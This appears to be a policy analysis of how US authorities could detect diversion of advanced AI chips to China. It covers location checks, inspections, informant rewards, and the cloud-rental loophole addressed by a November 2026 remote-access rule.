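| Megaspeed | Under investigation, denies wrongdoing | Silence from up to 50,000 chips, normal answers from the rest | Depends on when the missing chips arrived | Nvidia stopped its sales in June 2025 |
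| Earthmade | Owner charged | Silence from data-centre chips, probably nothing from gaming cards | By March 2024, for 2023 deliveries | Arrest in October 2026 |
| Florida | Four people charged | Possibly nothing, because the chips were A100s | January 2025, if the chips could answer | Charges in November 2025 |

In each of these cases, the check probably would not have shown that a chip was in China, because a slow response does not show where a chip is and the new owner could block the landmark server's requests.

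Nvidia's version of the check will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. By Epoch AI's figures, about 80,000 of the 157,000 chips in the alleged diversions were Blackwells, so a check confined to them would have covered about half.

### How many leads BIS would have to follow

When a chip doesn't respond to a location check, that is useful only if someone investigates. Suppose BIS monitors 10,000 exported chips, none of them smuggled, and 3% don't respond for innocent reasons, which leaves 300 leads to follow up. At the 0.45% failure rate, ordinary breakdowns would explain about 45 a year. The others might be spares or machines in a data hall that is still waiting for electricity.

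The cost depends on how quickly staff can rule out leads with innocent explanations. If an analyst needs two hours to compare an unresponsive chip with the shipping records and question the owner, the 300 leads would take 600 hours, a third of a working year. That would cost about $67,000 if an analyst costs $200,000 a year with overheads. If a tenth of the leads remained unexplained and those 30 chips were spread over four sites, visiting the sites at $15,000 each would add $60,000. The total would be about $13 a chip, for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars.

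For a million chips, the same assumptions give 30,000 leads, 33 analysts, 400 foreign visits and a cost of almost $13 million, which is under 3% of BIS's requested budget for 2027. Staffing would be a bigger obstacle than money. The 400 visits are almost four times the number of computers that the Commerce Department managed to check in fiscal year 1998, and Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS has outdated technology and already struggles to carry out its checks. They suggest that private auditors could do much of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

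BIS could save effort by ranking buyers by their share of silent chips instead of investigating each chip. A buyer with 1,000 chips would have about 30 silent ones on average and, if chips fell silent independently, would very rarely have more than 50. A buyer of the same size with 37% of its chips unaccounted for, like Megaspeed, would have 370. BIS could visit that buyer first and handle the others by email.

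The assumption of independence fails when a new data centre opens late, which is common, because all its chips are then silent together. From a distance, an honest buyer with a delayed building looks the same as a smuggler. Delayed buildings would probably take up more of the inspectors' time than broken chips, but visits to them are also the most informative, because the inspector can see whether the building exists and open some boxes.

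A careful smuggler could keep the share of silent chips close to normal by diverting only a few from each delivery. A buyer who took 10 chips out of 1,000 would have about 40 silent instead of 30, which BIS could easily miss. If the buyers of a million chips all did this, only 10,000 chips would leak. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2025 alone is 280,000, so a check that limited smugglers to taking a few chips per delivery would have stopped most of the smuggling.

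### Inspections, returns, records and informants

**Random return requests** would reach chips that have never been switched on. If BIS asks for n chips chosen at random and a share f of the buyer's chips is missing, the chance that at least one request is for a missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

Assuming 37% of Megaspeed's chips were diverted, location requests to ten randomly chosen chips would have had a 99% chance of reaching at least one diverted chip. If a large buyer had diverted 1% of its chips, BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance.

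The method would have suited Megaspeed well, because the company could not have used boxed servers as an excuse. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few places where diversion is likely, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and have BIS lend the owner a replacement while it examines the chip. An owner could still put a missing chip's serial number on one of its other chips, but embassy staff could catch this by powering up the chip and checking its signature. This check would also partly answer CSET's objection that the method is insecure.

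Inspections give the clearest evidence when inspectors know what to expect. BIS's export records show what a buyer has received over the years, but only data centres in a special programme for approved users must keep an inventory of what they still have and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people who meet them, test whether the servers work and examine the stickers for tampering. Inspectors who had switched on a few machines in the South-East Asian warehouse would have found the dummy servers.

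An on-site inspection shows only what is there that day. Epoch AI describes a broker, known as William, who placed a $120 million order so large that Nvidia insisted on sending staff to see the equipment installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Inspections had a similar limitation in Iraq, where the IAEA failed to discover a secret weapons programme partly because it concentrated on particular facilities. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could now replace the live video with an AI-generated one.

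The same pair give **shipping audits** a low rating because smugglers forge documents and auditors can seldom follow a chip through a chain of foreign resellers. Yet Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators reconstructed the Earthmade case, and an earlier one in Los Angeles, from shipping and payment records. This was probably possible because investigators with legal powers can get records from banks and freight companies, which are harder for a smuggler to forge than an invoice. These records work well as proof but have usually arrived months or years late.

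Sellers can also stop a diversion before any chips ship. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against three people who allegedly tried to buy chips for China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*). The Daily Signal reports that they sought 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, and that the purchases had fallen through by February 2024. Nvidia and Supermicro had alerted law enforcement, and Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its customer checks working (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). A location check would not have helped, because no chips were shipped. Customer checks were much less useful against Supermicro's South-East Asian buyer, which allegedly had help from inside Supermicro with its false documents.

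**Rewards for informants** would be the best answer to that kind of scheme. The South-East Asian operation needed brokers, a logistics firm, people to repack boxes and someone to supply thousands of dummies, and any of them could have reported it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. On the same terms, a $100 million export fine would earn an informant at least $10 million. Paying only from recovered money would limit the government's costs, but it would weaken the incentive to report a shell company in Malaysia, which might have nothing to collect. Members of a small ring of relatives or friends would also be less likely to inform.

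Public records in China can help identify the final users of restricted chips, which a location check cannot do if a chip doesn't respond. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported on universities that had obtained chips despite American restrictions.

### When silence is evidence

Missing responses to a location check are strong evidence of smuggling when the buyer declared a connected data centre, the deadline has passed and most of the other chips at the site are responding. They are weaker evidence when the whole site is late, and weaker still when only one chip doesn't respond, because it could have failed.

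A buyer who says from the start that the data centre will stay offline can defeat the location check without having to lie about why the chips don't respond. BIS would then have to rely on visits and requests to return chips, which would be practical as long as few sites chose to be offline. A sudden rush of small companies asking for the offline exemption would be worth investigating.

A location check would not catch a chip that no one has recorded as exported. Someone could buy servers inside the United States and export them without declaring them, while records still showed them in California. The Chip Security Act applies to exports, so no one would check the location of those chips. To catch this, BIS would also need a record of domestic sales, or a tip from someone who knew about the shipment.

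Shell companies are a harder problem than data centres that don't respond, because by the time the deadline passes there may be nobody left to question. Even if the chips are lost, BIS still has their serial numbers and the name of the company that sold them. One vanished customer could be bad luck for a reseller, but if three vanished in a year, BIS would have a reason to hold the reseller's next shipment.

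## Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer can use advanced chips without bringing them into China by renting them in another country and accessing them over a network, which is called cloud rental. If a developer in Hangzhou rents servers in the Malaysian state of Johor, the chips respond to a landmark server on time and with genuine signatures, because they are in Johor. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would also correctly locate them there. The chips can pass every location check while a company that could not have bought them uses their computing power.

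Distance from the chips hardly matters to a renter. Someone who starts a training run from 3,000 km away and collects the finished model a month later will not notice a delay of tens of milliseconds. Stricter location checks could therefore push some buyers from smuggling chips to renting them, which was generally lawful until November 2026.

### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. The building belongs to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Malaysia's government is preparing an advisory for data-centre operators after Washington took action against companies in the country.

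Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for suspected diversion, also has an ordinary rental business. It sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). If Chinese customers used even a fifth of the roughly 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia's staff catalogued there, Megaspeed's would be the largest of the reported cases.

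In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Blackwells through Datasection, a Japanese company whose Osaka site held about 15,000 of them.

In each case, one or more non-Chinese companies stood between Nvidia and the user. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised, in guidance on the AI Diffusion Rule (a worldwide licensing scheme it never enforced), that different parties might own a data centre, guard it, own the chips, manage their digital security and use their computing power. In Johor, where YTL had the building, Speedmatrix ran the chips and Alibaba reportedly used them, an inspector counting the chips would have found none missing.

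### The law in December 2026

BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity through the cloud. The law firm Wiley Rein explains the reasoning in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated an export as the movement of something, such as a chip or a copy of a program, and a customer who runs a program on someone else's server and cannot download it receives neither.

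The rules on buying chips were stricter. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the buyer is elsewhere, such as in Singapore. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

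A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed an export licence to buy a rack of H200s. An unrelated Malaysian company could buy the same rack without one and rent it to the subsidiary.

BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, printed in the Federal Register, had already covered renting in one narrow case. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. Exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

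The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the general rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires an export licence when a seller knows that chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

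"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, and an H100 about 15,800, so the limit is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. Either cluster would be small by current standards, but 750 H100s averaging 40% of their peak speed would do about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, just under the EU's threshold for extra duties.

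The rule also affects chips that were exported before it existed. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence, and one that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

Renting is still not an export in itself. The licence requirement applies when someone exports chips, or moves them or puts them to a new use abroad, and Wiley Rein judges that this narrows the 2009 opinion but does not entirely overturn it. Chips that never leave the United States therefore appear to remain outside the rule. For those chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers'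 identities. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

The November rule may not last in its present form. BIS issued it without the usual public comment period, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), but is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

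The Remote Access Security Act would give these controls a firmer legal basis by letting BIS regulate remote access directly where national security or foreign policy is at risk, wherever the chips are. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025, and the House has passed it. The Senate has its own version but had not passed it when BIS issued the November rule.

### Finding out who the customer is

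Cloud providers already know who pays to use their chips. According to Ansari, they also record data for billing and fraud detection, including the type of chip, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn.

Cloud providers may not know who owns the company that pays them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that, in high-risk cases, chip exporters collect the names of a customer's owners, parent companies and executives and compare them with government blacklists. Cloud providers could run the same checks. Commercial software can search company registers for hidden links, but it misses links the registers don't record.

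Safety features built into chips add almost nothing when the chips are rented. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* shows that a customer with no special access can tell an H200 from a B200, a Blackwell chip made of two joined pieces of silicon, by timing how the GPU reaches its memory. This protects the renter from a provider that bills for one chip and supplies another, but it does not identify the renter.

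Providers also have reasons not to ask who their customers are. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a customer renting 750 H100s around the clock pays about $13 million a year. The November rule also applies only to companies that know whom they are supplying. BIS guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid such knowledge, and requires them to inquire when there are warning signs. An investigator still has to show that a provider noticed the signs.

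A chip licence tied to one customer would make the chip run only jobs that carried that customer's signature. This would stop a provider from secretly giving the capacity to someone else while its bills showed the approved name. But a front company could still run jobs for its real owner, so the licence would be only as reliable as the identity check behind it. An honest provider can already close an account, so it would gain little from the licence, and it would have to let an outside authority approve its customers.

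### Checking what the provider sold

Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity each customer received. The provider would estimate each customer's total operations from the chip-hours used and how busy the chips were, check the totals against its bills and report them twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium and consider it fairly invasive.

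Signed usage records from the chips would make these audits harder to cheat. A provider with 10,000 chips has 43.8 million chip-hours to sell in half a year. Suppose it bills for 30 million and says the chips were otherwise idle. If the chips' own records showed 40 million busy hours, someone used 10 million hours that don't appear on any bill, equal to about 2,300 chips running full time. A dishonest provider could hide those hours by adding them to a real customer's account, so the auditor would also have to ask customers what they used. Honest providers also have reason to resist metering, because a rival who saw the figures could work out which developer was preparing a large model.

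Reports of large training runs would need less detail. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, covered providers whose clusters had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, roughly 130 times the limit in the November rule. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The chip could add evidence of whether those hours were used for training or inference. Some of the largest providers also develop AI models, so they would be reporting on themselves.

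Attestation of the workload matters most when customers use confidential computing, which hides their work from the provider. It could also help enforce the limits of an exemption in the November rule, which requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos people see online. The exemption covers part of the business of two of the most likely renters, Alibaba, which runs online shops, and ByteDance, which runs TikTok. Providers have a commercial reason to accept a customer's claim that it is only recommending products.

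A chip could confirm that a program matched one the customer registered as a recommender. But recommenders are also neural networks that companies train on GPUs, so someone would have to examine each program before approving it and again whenever the customer changed it.

### An order split among several providers

Renting 6,000 H100s for a year would cost a Chinese developer about $105 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the developer rented them all from one provider in Malaysia, the order would be eight times the limit and would need an export licence.

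If the developer rented 750 chips from each of eight unconnected providers, every lot would be just under the limit. The developer might not even have to hide its name, as long as none of the eight had other Chinese customers to add to the total. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit also covers "linked" data centres that work as a unified whole. If the developer connected the eight sites to train one model, they might count as linked, though each provider would see only its own end of the connection. The developer could avoid linking the sites by running separate experiments at each one.

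Shell companies would protect the customer if BIS lowered the limit or began adding up each customer's orders across providers. If each shell company cost $20,000 a year to register and run, 24 of them would add less than 0.5% to the rent. Their main drawback is that each one gives a provider another chance to discover the real customer. The table assumes that each provider has an independent 10% chance of doing so.

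| Number of lots | H100s in each | Processing performance of each lot | Chance that at least one provider discovers the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 95 million | 10% |
| 8 | 750 | 11.9 million | 57% |
| 24 | 250 | 4.0 million | 92% |

Whether that 92% worries the developer depends on what the provider does after a discovery. If the provider only cancels the contract, the developer loses 250 chips, about 4% of its order, and rents replacements elsewhere under a new name. If the provider also shares the director's name, the bank account and the addresses from which engineers logged in, the other 23 providers can search their own records for them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a platform for sharing this information, modelled on the way American banks share signs of fraud.

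The chips could contribute attested fingerprints of the programs customers ran. The same unusual program running under three customers' names would be a strong lead, although the developer could change the fingerprint by altering one line in each copy. The larger obstacle is commercial, because a provider would have to share information about its customers with competitors who want those customers.

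### Whether renting leaves more control than selling

One argument for renting out chips instead of selling them is that a provider can close an account in minutes, whereas diverted chips are hard to track or reclaim, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. The provider also keeps records of use, while a chip in a Chinese company's own data centre does not have to send any.

The November rule can affect a Malaysian data centre that bought its chips in 2024, because the owner will want more chips later. It gives Washington no such influence over chips that smugglers have already taken to China, and little over the H200s that Washington has licensed for sale there. If the American government wants Chinese companies to have some use of American chips, as its H200 policy implies, renting out the same chips abroad would let it reverse that decision later.

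The argument is weaker for training, because a developer who has copied a trained model home keeps it after the provider closes the account and can run it on Huawei's chips. Cutting off access does much more damage to a company that needs rented chips every day to answer its users' questions. Rental is therefore easiest to control for inference, but the November rule is mainly about training. A provider could try to stop customers from copying models out, but this is hard because a large model fits on a single hard drive.

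The power to cut off a customer also belongs to the provider and the government of the country where it operates. Washington's main threat is to refuse future chips, which matters little to a company set up to serve one Chinese customer with no plans to buy more. To compensate, the rule warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip licensing. That threat may matter in Malaysia, whose data-centre industry depends on American chips.

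Rental can also give Chinese developers better hardware than they could buy. The reported cases in Jakarta and Osaka involved Blackwell chips, which are not for sale in China. A fair comparison between renting and selling would use the same chip for both.

Location checks cannot identify who is renting a chip, but they can help detect whether it has left the provider's data centre. Control over rented chips lasts only while they stay there, and a provider about to lose its Chinese customers might sell them the servers instead. The temptation will be strongest around 17 February 2027, when providers without a licence are due to stop serving Chinese companies above the limit. If chips in Johor or Jakarta stopped responding to location checks in the following weeks, BIS would know which data centres to visit first.
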